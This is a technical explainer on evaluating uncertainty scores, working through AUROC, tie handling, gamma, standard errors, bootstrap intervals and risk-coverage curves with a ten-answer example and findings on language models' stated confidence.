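# AUROC, Calibration Error and Log-Likelihood as Measures of Uncertainty Quality

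## What does it mean for an uncertainty score to be good?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust a model's individual predictions. A model that classifies images or answers questions can give each prediction an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is less trustworthy. A hospital may send the scans with the highest scores to a radiologist, and a chatbot may decline to answer when the score is too high. Whether this helps depends on the quality of the scores, for which researchers have several standard measures: the AUROC, abstention curves, expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL). These measures test different things, so a score can do very well on one and fail another.

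A typical use of uncertainty scores is gated automation, where a language model's answer goes out without review if its confidence clears a threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several ways of computing the confidence, at a threshold of 0.5. A dedicated confidence head (an extra output attached to the model) released 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it released were right. A simpler linear model released 75% of the right answers, but only 91% of the answers it released were right. The language model was the same in both cases, so the better score reduced the error rate among released answers from 9% to 5%.

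### The setting

Each input x has a prediction ŷ and an uncertainty score u, which may be any real number. The correctness label r is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, assuming the marking is accurate, which is not guaranteed for free-text answers. Some methods report a confidence c, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the prediction is correct, which can be converted to an uncertainty score by setting u = 1 − c. Converting other uncertainty scores to confidences is harder. For example, a variance of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular confidence until someone uses labelled data to fit a recalibration map, a function that turns variances into probabilities.

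A test set doesn't record the true uncertainty of a prediction. Suppose a classifier labels a blurry photograph "wolf", and 30% of the photographs that look exactly like this one show a dog. The ideal uncertainty score would be 0.3, but the test set holds one such photograph with one label, so it shows only whether the prediction was right. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) expresses this ideal as the probability of misclassification, φ(x) = P(Y ≠ ŷ | X = x), where Y is the true answer and ŷ is the predicted one, and notes that a test set never reveals it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls a confidence that equals the true probability of being correct on every input "impossible to measure".

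The usual workaround is to check the scores against errors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 146 do this.

Errors are a noisy substitute for φ. A prediction with a 10% chance of being wrong will sometimes be wrong, even though its low score was appropriate. A single case is therefore weak evidence about a score's quality, and even a score equal to φ everywhere would usually be lower for some wrong predictions than for some right ones. Averaging over many predictions solves this problem. Pignet and colleagues proved that, for binary classification and in the limit of a large test set, a score reaches the highest possible AUROC exactly when it ranks inputs as φ does. We can therefore identify the right ordering from recorded errors even though we can't observe φ.

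### A score as a forecast of loss

There is no accepted definition of uncertainty, as Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *DEUP*. They start instead from the loss, the penalty that a task attaches to a bad prediction. The quantity of interest is then the expected loss of a predictor f at an input x:

R(f, x) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

R depends on the loss ℓ. In regression with squared loss, R equals σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², the variance of the target plus the squared distance between the prediction and the target's true mean. For a perfect predictor, R is just the variance. In classification with log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class), R for a perfect predictor is the entropy of the true class distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R is the probability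 of an error, φ. Checking scores against correctness labels therefore tests how well they predict zero-one loss.

*URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi et al., 2023), a benchmark that ranks pretrained image models by the AUROC of their uncertainty scores, summarizes this view as "Uncertainty quantification is loss prediction." Some systems apply this literally. For example, *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) attaches a small network to an image classifier and trains it to predict the classifier's loss on each image.

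The choice of loss can change which of two predictions looks safer. Suppose a three-class model gives correct probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for one image and 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 for another. The second prediction is less likely to be wrong (45% against 50%), but its entropy is higher (1.00 against 0.69, in natural logarithms). *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) derives total uncertainty under zero-one loss as 1 minus the largest class probability. Under log loss, total uncertainty is the entropy. A user who only cares whether the answer is right should prefer the zero-one measure, at least when the probabilities are good. *LOCUS* (2026) argues more broadly that common uncertainty proxies are only loosely related to the loss that matters in deployment.

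A classifier that outputs probabilities already implies a forecast of its own loss. If it gives class 1 the probability p, and p is right, its expected squared loss is p(1 − p). *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for binary classification, a separately trained loss predictor can meaningfully beat this forecast only where the classifier's probabilities are off for some group of inputs that the loss predictor can identify. An extra scoring head on a well-trained classifier should therefore gain little unless it has information the classifier lacked, such as a doctor's notes alongside an X-ray.

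Predicting loss well isn't quite enough, though. Gollakota and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1/2 on every input. Its squared loss is 1/4 whatever the label, so its built-in forecast of that loss is perfect, but its output carries no information about the labels.

### Common scores and their ranges

Uncertainty scores come from very different places in a model, and most of them were never meant as probabilities.

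| Score | What it is | Range | A higher value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | The largest of the K class probabilities | 1/K to 1 | more trust |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p over the K class probabilities | 0 to log K | less trust |
| Sequence log-likelihood | The sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer | −∞ to 0 | more trust |
| Predicted variance | The spread that the model gives around its prediction | 0 to ∞ | less trust |
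| Embedding norm | The length of the vector by which the network represents the input | 0 to ∞ | more trust |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that a language model writes about its own answer | 0 to 100%, or words | more trust |

If higher values of a score suggest more trust, its sign has to be flipped before it can be used as u. Otherwise, a good ranking is reversed.

The ranges of these scores also cause problems because they depend on the number of classes. With K classes, maximum class probability cannot fall below 1/K, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, so a two-class model's confidence in its chosen class is always at least 50%, however badly it performs. Maximum entropy increases with the number of classes, from about 2.3 for ten classes to 6.9 for a thousand, so an entropy of 2 is close to the maximum with ten classes but modest with a thousand.

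Log-likelihood has no lower bound, and it falls as answers get longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a total of about −1.05, and a hundred such tokens give about −10.5, though the model was equally sure of every token. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by normalising the likelihood by length.

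Variance depends on units. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000 but doesn't change how the predictions rank by variance. A model's predicted variance can also be wrong. Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation at every point, to data with a gap in the middle. In the gap, the true function was well outside the band given by the standard deviation.

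Kirchhof and colleagues found that networks tend to give images from unfamiliar datasets shorter embedding vectors, although nobody trained them to. The inverse of a vector's length, or norm, can therefore act as an uncertainty score, even though it doesn't look like a probability. A stated confidence such as "90% confident" does look like one, but Liang and colleagues report that such statements are often overconfident.

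### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good in two senses. Ranking quality, also called discrimination, is how reliably the score gives wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones, whatever its numerical values. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the fraction of predictions that are correct. For example, 80% of the predictions given confidence 0.8 should be correct.

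Lamb and colleagues use two answers, one wrong and one right, to show that neither calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. If both answers get a confidence of 0.5, calibration is perfect, since half of the answers at 0.5 are correct, but the score doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. If the wrong answer gets 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but the confidence is far too high, averaging 0.945 when only half of the answers are correct.

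Two answers are too few to estimate anything from, so the example only establishes the logic, but something similar happens in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that a model puts into words, a consensus signal from its behaviour and a signal from its internals. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of the verbal one, where resolution is the extent to which accuracy differs between predictions with different confidence. A reader could not have seen this difference from the ECEs alone, although the comparison isn't entirely clean because each signal's ECE comes from a different set of questions.

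The word "calibration" has more than one meaning in this literature. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it for rank-ordering outcomes, while acknowledging that other work also uses it for matching frequencies. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often report ranking results as calibration. Of the 146 papers in their survey that check scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. A paper may therefore claim that a model has "well-calibrated uncertainty" without any evidence about frequencies.

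Which property matters depends on how the user will use the score. If a clinic has time to review the 50 most doubtful scans out of 1,000, only the order of the scores matters. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) makes the same point about selective prediction, in which a system withholds its most uncertain outputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) connects this with loss prediction, showing that the better a model can predict its own mistakes, the smaller the ranking error. But a user who has to weigh a possible error against the price of a second opinion needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 20%, which can't be determined from the order alone.

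AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random correct one, with ties counting half, so it tests only ranking. An abstention curve tests how useful the ranking is in practice by tracking errors as the system withholds more of its most uncertain predictions. ECE tests calibration by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. NLL tests calibration and informativeness together by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

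### Ten answers

To see how these measures are calculated, suppose a model has answered ten questions, each answer has an uncertainty score, and someone has marked each answer correct or incorrect.

| Answer | Uncertainty score u | Correctness label r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | right |
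| 6 | 1.3 | 1 | right |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0 | wrong |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1 | right |
| 9 | 3.6 | 0 | wrong |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0 | wrong |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 60%. The scores might be variances or negated log-likelihoods; we can't tell which from the values alone. They are unbounded, meaning they have no fixed range and can't be read as probabilities. A score of 5.0 for answer 10 and 2.5 for answer 8 doesn't mean that answer 10 is twice as likely to be wrong.

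The score carries some information, since the three least uncertain answers are right and the two most uncertain are wrong. But answer 4 is wrong despite a low score of 0.5, and answer 8 is right despite a fairly high score of 2.5. We can't check calibration yet, because we haven't assigned a probability of being correct to a score of 0.5 or 2.5.

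## What does the AUROC of uncertainty against correctness measure?

In symbols, the definition of AUROC is

AUROC = P(u_W > u_R) + ½ P(u_W = u_R)

Here u_W is the score of a randomly drawn wrong answer and u_R is the score of a randomly drawn right one. Computing the AUROC on a test set involves pairing every wrong answer with every right one and counting the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score. The ten answers give 4 × 6 = 24 pairs.

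| Wrong answer | Its score u | Right answers with a lower score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 9 | 3.6 | all six | 6 of 6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | all six | 6 of 6 |

That makes 20 pairs out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.833. Answer 4 accounts for three of the four lost pairs.

### The area under a curve

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which refers to a second definition of the measure. Suppose a system flags every answer whose uncertainty is at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. The curve plots the share of errors caught (vertical axis) against the share of correct answers flagged (horizontal axis).

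| Threshold | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| above 5.0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 3.6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 2.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 1.8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The curve moves up whenever the threshold reaches a wrong answer and right whenever it reaches a correct one. Each step to the right adds a strip that is 1/6 wide and as high as the share of errors caught so far. That height is 0.5 for answer 8, 0.75 for answers 6 and 5, and 1 for answers 3, 2 and 1. The area is therefore (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.833, the same as before.

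The height of the strip at a given correct answer is the share of wrong answers with higher uncertainty, which is also the share of that answer's pairs that the score ranks correctly. Averaging these heights over the correct answers gives the area under the curve, so the area equals the share of all pairs ranked correctly. If a wrong and a correct answer have the same score, the threshold reaches both at once and the curve moves diagonally, which cuts the rectangle for that pair in half. Modern Descartes' *Understanding the AUROC metric* (2019) turns this argument into a short program that sorts the cases once and keeps a running count instead of comparing every pair.

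The standard reference for the equivalence is a radiology paper, *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982). It used 109 brain scans that a reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Counting pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve. In our setting, wrong answers replace diseased patients, and uncertainty replaces the reader's rating. The equivalence holds however the scores are distributed, so it applies to variances and log-likelihoods as well as ratings.

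Many papers state the definition the other way round. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), for instance, measures how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The number is the same, because this version reverses both the score and the class it is meant to detect.

### Reading the value

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) explains AUROC as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win. An AUROC of 0.833 means you win five times in six, while 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. At 1 you always win, and some confidence threshold perfectly separates the correct predictions from the incorrect ones.

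A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but a score with an AUROC of 0.5 may still be related to correctness. Suppose four answers, in order of increasing uncertainty, are right, wrong, wrong, right. The score ranks two of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5, yet both errors are in the middle of the range. If that pattern held in a large dataset, the score would be quite informative. Its AUROC would still be about 0.5, because AUROC exceeds 0.5 only when wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones.

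Values below 0.5 mean that wrong answers tend to have *lower* uncertainty than right ones. The first thing to check is the sign of the score. Passing maximum class probability to a function that expects uncertainty reverses the ranking of every pair, so the result is 1 minus the true AUROC. The ten answers would then get 4/24, or 0.167. An AUROC that far below 0.5 on a large test set usually comes from a bug.

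An AUROC below 0.5 isn't always caused by a sign error. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases of a question and across repeated samples. For Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.761 for paraphrasing and 0.636 for repeated sampling. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 0.334 and 0.383. A simple sign error would have reversed the trivia results too, so the maths results need another explanation. The marking may be responsible, because the paper counts an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with the reference answer, which is a crude test for arithmetic. Reversing the score would turn 0.334 into 0.666 on the same data, but anyone who decides to do this after seeing the result should confirm it on new questions.

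AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If each of the six right answers appeared twice in the test set, accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, but the score would rank 40 of 48 pairs correctly and the AUROC would still be 0.833.

### Only the order counts

Replacing u with g(u), where g is any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm of a positive score, leaves the AUROC unchanged. Every pair keeps its result, because g(u_W) > g(u_R) exactly when u_W > u_R, and g(u_W) = g(u_R) exactly when u_W = u_R. Raising the score of answer 10 from 5.0 to 5,000 doesn't change the AUROC either, because that score was already the highest.

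AUROC works for unbounded scores because it depends only on how they rank the predictions. A variance and its square root, the standard deviation, therefore always get the same AUROC. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) note in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* that a score must lie between 0 and 1 to be calibrated, but can be any real number if it is used for ranking. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* because they wanted to compare the confidence that models state with the agreement between repeated samples, and neither could be trusted as a probability.

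The function has to be the same for every answer, though. Dividing each log-likelihood by the length of its answer can change the ranking, because the divisor differs between answers.

Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues say that it can't change AUROC, while Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved the AUROC of the ImageNet classifiers they tested. Both can be right because they measure confidence differently. Sarfati and colleagues use a single probability that an answer is correct, which temperature scaling transforms by a strictly increasing function. Galil and colleagues use the largest of many class probabilities, and how much that changes depends on the other classes. Take one image with class probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another with 0.55,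 0.225 and 0.225. At T = 2, the largest probability stays at 0.50 for the first image but drops from 0.55 to 0.44 for the second, so the two images swap places in the confidence ranking.

AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked, so it can't detect probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models that return a probability with each answer they select. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, so it separated right from wrong answers fairly well but badly overstated its chances of being right. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found a similar problem. The model Solar Decide had a slightly higher AUROC than Kev 4B (0.811 against 0.784, with overlapping intervals). But among answers with a stated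 probability of at least 0.90, Solar Decide was wrong 10.8% of the time and Kev 4B only 3.0%, though Kev 4B gave far fewer answers that much confidence.

### Ties and round numbers

If a score is constant, every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, the average result of breaking it with a coin flip, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Code that counts ties as wins would wrongly give a constant score a perfect AUROC of 1.

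Rounding a score creates ties. Suppose a system reports only "low" for the five answers with scores below 1 and "high" for the rest. The "high" group then holds three wrong and two right answers, and the "low" group holds one wrong and four right. Of the 24 pairs, 12 are in the correct order, 2 are in the wrong order and 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC falls from 0.833 to (12 + 5)/24 = 0.708. Counting the ties as correct would have given 0.917, and counting them as wrong would have given 0.5.

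Ties matter in practice because language models give their confidence in round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three question sets. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1% of answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4%. Changing the scale to 0–73 reduced the rounding, but 76.8% of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five, down from 94.2%.

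Other 2026 papers report the same pattern.

- Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used eight different values on a sentiment dataset, and that more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.
- In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), stated confidence offered a median of six levels at which a user could set a threshold, and a median of 58% of cases shared a single level.
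- In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave 90 or more on 91% of items. Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of items, and its AUROC was 0.498, almost what a constant would get.

When a model gives most of its answers the same confidence value, the AUROC depends on the few answers with other values. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for small models that put 87% to 97% of their answers at the top of the scale. It notes that the remaining 3% to 13% drive the ranking. At 3%, a test of 500 questions would have 15 such answers.

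A large tie also limits how high the AUROC can go, and this limit can be used to check published numbers. Dai and Wang report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of answers with a confidence of 100 and on 78% of answers overall. If so, a confidence of 100 carried almost no information about correctness. With 68.4% of answers tied at 100, even a perfect ordering of the rest would give an AUROC of only about 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79. These figures are averages over three datasets, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. An AUROC near 0.79 is plausible in itself, since *Screen Before You Interpret* found 0.765 for the same model on other questions.

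Coarse scores aren't always bad ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that matched how often its own repeated answers were correct. The trained model said almost nothing except 5% and 95%, yet its AUROC on trivia questions was 0.774, against 0.554 before training. For a score with two values, AUROC has a simple form:

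AUROC = ½ (1 + share of errors caught − share of correct answers flagged)

Used as a flag, the 5% level marked about 77% of the model's errors and about 22% of its correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.774. The entropy of the untrained model's first token, a continuous score, had an AUROC of only 0.701. A score with two well-chosen levels can therefore rank better than a continuous one, but it can't rank answers within a level. A reviewer with time for only a tenth of the cases would have to choose among hundreds of answers at 5%.

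Scores computed from token probabilities have far fewer exact ties, even when most of them are close to 0 or 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined the probabilities that language models gave to their verdicts on maths solutions. Between 68% and 96% of the scores were close to 0 or 1, but the largest group of identical scores contained 173 of the 4,883 records. Scores of 0.9991 and 0.9993 are both near 1, but they still rank differently when AUROC is computed, unless they are rounded first.

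### Gamma and research on human confidence

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades: is someone more confident when they are right? Their usual measure is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. If C is the number of pairs in the correct order and D the number in the wrong order, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Without ties, C/(C + D) is the AUROC and D/(C + D) is 1 minus the AUROC. Gamma is the difference between them, so it equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten answers, gamma is (20 − 4)/24 = 0.667. Gamma ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the score separates correct from incorrect answers only at chance level.

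The formula does not hold when there are ties, because gamma drops tied pairs while AUROC counts each as half. Rounding the ten scores to "low" and "high" raises gamma to (12 − 2)/(12 + 2) = 0.714, even though the rounded scores carry less information. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show this with a made-up participant who predicts which of 50 word pairs she will remember. Gamma is 0.904 when her predictions are sorted into ten bins, 0.915 with five bins and 0.932 with two. AUROC calculated from the same counts falls from 0.94 to 0.93 to 0.84.

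Higham and Higham recommend computing AUROC first and converting it to gamma with the formula above. In 31 of their 36 simulations, this came closer to the true gamma of the underlying, unrounded feeling of confidence, though the estimate tended to be too low. That is an error for a psychologist, who uses the rating scale only to measure the feeling. It matters less to someone deploying a language model, because they receive only the rounded number, and the lower AUROC is the correct assessment of that number.

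In this literature, telling your own right answers from your wrong ones is called a "type-2" task, to distinguish it from the original task of answering correctly. Some papers on language models have adopted the term. For example, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports type-2 AUROCs between 0.760 and 0.847 for four models on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the score.

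Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested gamma, type-2 AUROC and 15 other measures on human data. He lowered some confidence ratings on correct trials and raised some on incorrect ones, and all 17 measures fell as they should. Many of them also depended strongly on how well people did the task, so they may mislead when used to compare different models. The measures were also noisy on small samples. Altering 2% of the trials lowered them by about one standard deviation when each calculation used 400 trials, but by only about a third of a standard deviation when it used 50.

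### Standard errors

The AUROC of a test set is an estimate, and a different sample of questions would give a different value. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error. With n_W wrong answers, n_R right answers and an AUROC of A,

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n_W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_R − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n_W n_R)

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than one random right answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two random right ones. These terms are necessary because the pairs aren't independent. A single wrong answer with low uncertainty, like answer 4, puts many pairs in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These come from one family of distributions, but they got nearly the same standard errors with other distributions.

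Suppose the AUROC is 0.8 on 1,000 answers. Then Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. If 500 of the answers are wrong, the standard error is about 0.014, and a 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 0.83. If only 20 are wrong, the standard error is about 0.060 and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92, which includes both mediocre and excellent scores.

Adding correct answers hardly reduces the standard error. With 20 wrong answers out of 10,000 and an AUROC of 0.8, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is still about 0.060. Precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, N. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the standard error is at most roughly 1/(2√N). For 20 wrong answers this gives 0.11, nearly twice the Hanley–McNeil figure, so the rule is conservative.

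The AUROC is hard to estimate for strong models because they make few errors. In the rheumatology tests, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors on a set of specialty-training exam questions to assess how well their uncertainty ranked their answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports an AUROC only when there are at least five right and five wrong answers. This minimum is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.8 from five wrong and 95 right answers has a standard error of about 0.12. With five of each, the standard error is about 0.15, and the usual interval of two standard errors either side would extend past 1, the highest possible AUROC.

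Detecting a difference between two scores' AUROCs takes even more errors. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 requires 176 wrong and 176 right cases for each score, if the two scores are tested on separate cases. A model that is wrong 2% of the time needs about 8,800 questions to produce 176 errors.

### The bootstrap

Most recent papers compute the confidence interval with the bootstrap instead of a formula. Researchers draw answers from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then compute its AUROC. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* used 10,000 resamples to get an interval of 0.869 to 0.918 for GPT-6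 Luna Decisions, whose AUROC was 0.895 on 1,271 answers. When errors are rare, some resamples contain none, so their AUROC is undefined. Researchers usually discard these resamples, but if there are many, the test set is too small for the interval to be reliable.

A paired bootstrap is better for comparing two scores on the same answers. It computes both AUROCs on each resample of the answers, records the difference, and then takes the middle 95% of the differences. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this with 2,000 resamples to compare a model's verification of its own answer with the average likelihood of the answer.

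Pairing helps because both scores are evaluated on the same resampled examples. If a resample includes many errors that are easy to spot, both AUROCs go up and the difference changes little. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.060. Treating them as independent gives the difference a standard error of 0.085, but if their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is actually 0.038. Two separate intervals can therefore overlap even when one score is clearly better. Making many comparisons can lead to the opposite mistake of finding a difference between equally good scores. Out of 20 comparisons between such scores, one 95% interval will exclude zero on average. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares many models and datasets without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it rightly calls its intervals exploratory.

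Resampling single answers is wrong when several answers belong to the same question. Sarfati and colleagues tested maths reasoning on 145 competition problems with four attempts each, or 580 answers in total. Four attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than attempts at four different problems. In the extreme case where all four always agree in both correctness and score, the 580 answers carry only as much information as 145 independent ones, and an ordinary bootstrap would give half the correct standard error. Sarfati and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole problems and keeping all four attempts at each.

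The error bar on an AUROC also depends on what is resampled. Del and colleagues report an AUROC of 66.4 ± 7.6 (out of 100) for stated confidence on 60 competition maths problems, and 78.7 ± 1.0 on 1,351 maths questions. They resample the model's responses to each question but keep the questions fixed, so the ± figures measure how much the result would change if the same models answered the same questions again. The result would vary more with new questions, and for the set of 60 problems even ± 7.6 probably understates the uncertainty.

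## What do abstention curves add?

Users can't work out from an AUROC of 0.833 how many errors they will see, because that also depends on how many answers the system withholds and how often the model is wrong overall. In selective prediction, a system withholds its most uncertain answers. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. The usual abstention curve plots selective risk against coverage.

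### The risk-coverage curve

To draw the curve for the ten answers, start with the least uncertain one and add the others in order of increasing uncertainty.

| Coverage | Answer added | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 (right) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 (right) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 (right) | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 (wrong) | 1 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 5 (right) | 1 | 0.200 |
| 60% | 6 (right) | 1 | 0.167 |
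| 70% | 7 (wrong) | 2 | 0.286 |
| 80% | 8 (right) | 2 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 9 (wrong) | 3 | 0.333 |
| 100% | 10 (wrong) | 4 | 0.400 |

At 60% coverage, five of the six accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 83%. But the system withholds one right answer, number 8, along with three errors.

Withholding more answers doesn't always lower the risk. Cutting coverage from 60% to 40% raises the risk from 17% to 25%, because the system drops two correct answers and keeps answer 4, which is wrong.

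Some papers plot accuracy against the share of answers withheld, which gives the same curve with both axes reversed. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) used such curves in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* to test the assumption that the best classifier without abstention is also the best with it, and found that it often isn't. In one simulation, a support vector machine was right about 87% of the time and a random forest 85% when both answered every case, but the random forest was more accurate when both withheld half their answers. They recommend choosing the classifier that reaches the required accuracy with the fewest rejections or, if the acceptable rejection rate is known instead, the one with the highest accuracy at that rate.

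Like AUROC, the curve needs only an ordering, so it also works for unbounded scores. Ties need a convention, and *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the expected risk over random orderings of tied cases. With this convention, a constant score on the ten answers has a risk of 0.4 at every coverage. But a real threshold can't split a tie, so a system that reports only "low" and "high" uncertainty, for five answers each, can run at 50% or 100% coverage but nothing in between.

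Unlike AUROC, the curve also depends on the model's accuracy. Its right-hand end is the model's overall error rate, and accuracy limits the rest of the curve too. If a model is right on a share p of cases and answers a share c of all cases, its selective accuracy can't exceed min(1, p/c), however good the score. The ten answers reach this limit at 80% coverage, where it is 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking the ceiling, meaning the accuracy that a perfect ranking would achieve, before comparing uncertainty scores. They tested eight small language models on diagnosing rare diseases. For the rarest diseases, no model put the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. Even with a perfect ranking, a model that answered only a tenth of those cases would be right at most 46% of the time, so no improvement to the uncertainty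 score could meet a target of 50% accuracy.

### AURC and excess AURC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarizing the curve by its area, the AURC. With n answers, it is the average selective risk over the n possible coverages:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here R_k is the selective risk when the system accepts the k least uncertain answers. The last column of the table averages 0.189. Lower is better, and a random ordering would average 0.4, the error rate.

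No score can bring the AURC to zero here, because full coverage includes all four errors. The best possible ordering puts them last, which gives an AURC of (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/10 = 0.113. Subtracting this from the actual AURC gives the excess AURC, 0.076.

Geifman and colleagues introduced the subtraction to allow comparisons across problems, but it only partly removes the effect of accuracy. On a large test set with error rate r, the best possible AURC is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). A random score has an AURC of r, so its excess AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.31 for a model that is wrong 40% of the time and 0.05 for one that is wrong 5% of the time, although the score is equally uninformative in both cases. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) also reports that excess AURC remains sensitive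 to accuracy. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) nevertheless adopts excess AURC as its main measure on the grounds that it is comparable across models of different accuracy.

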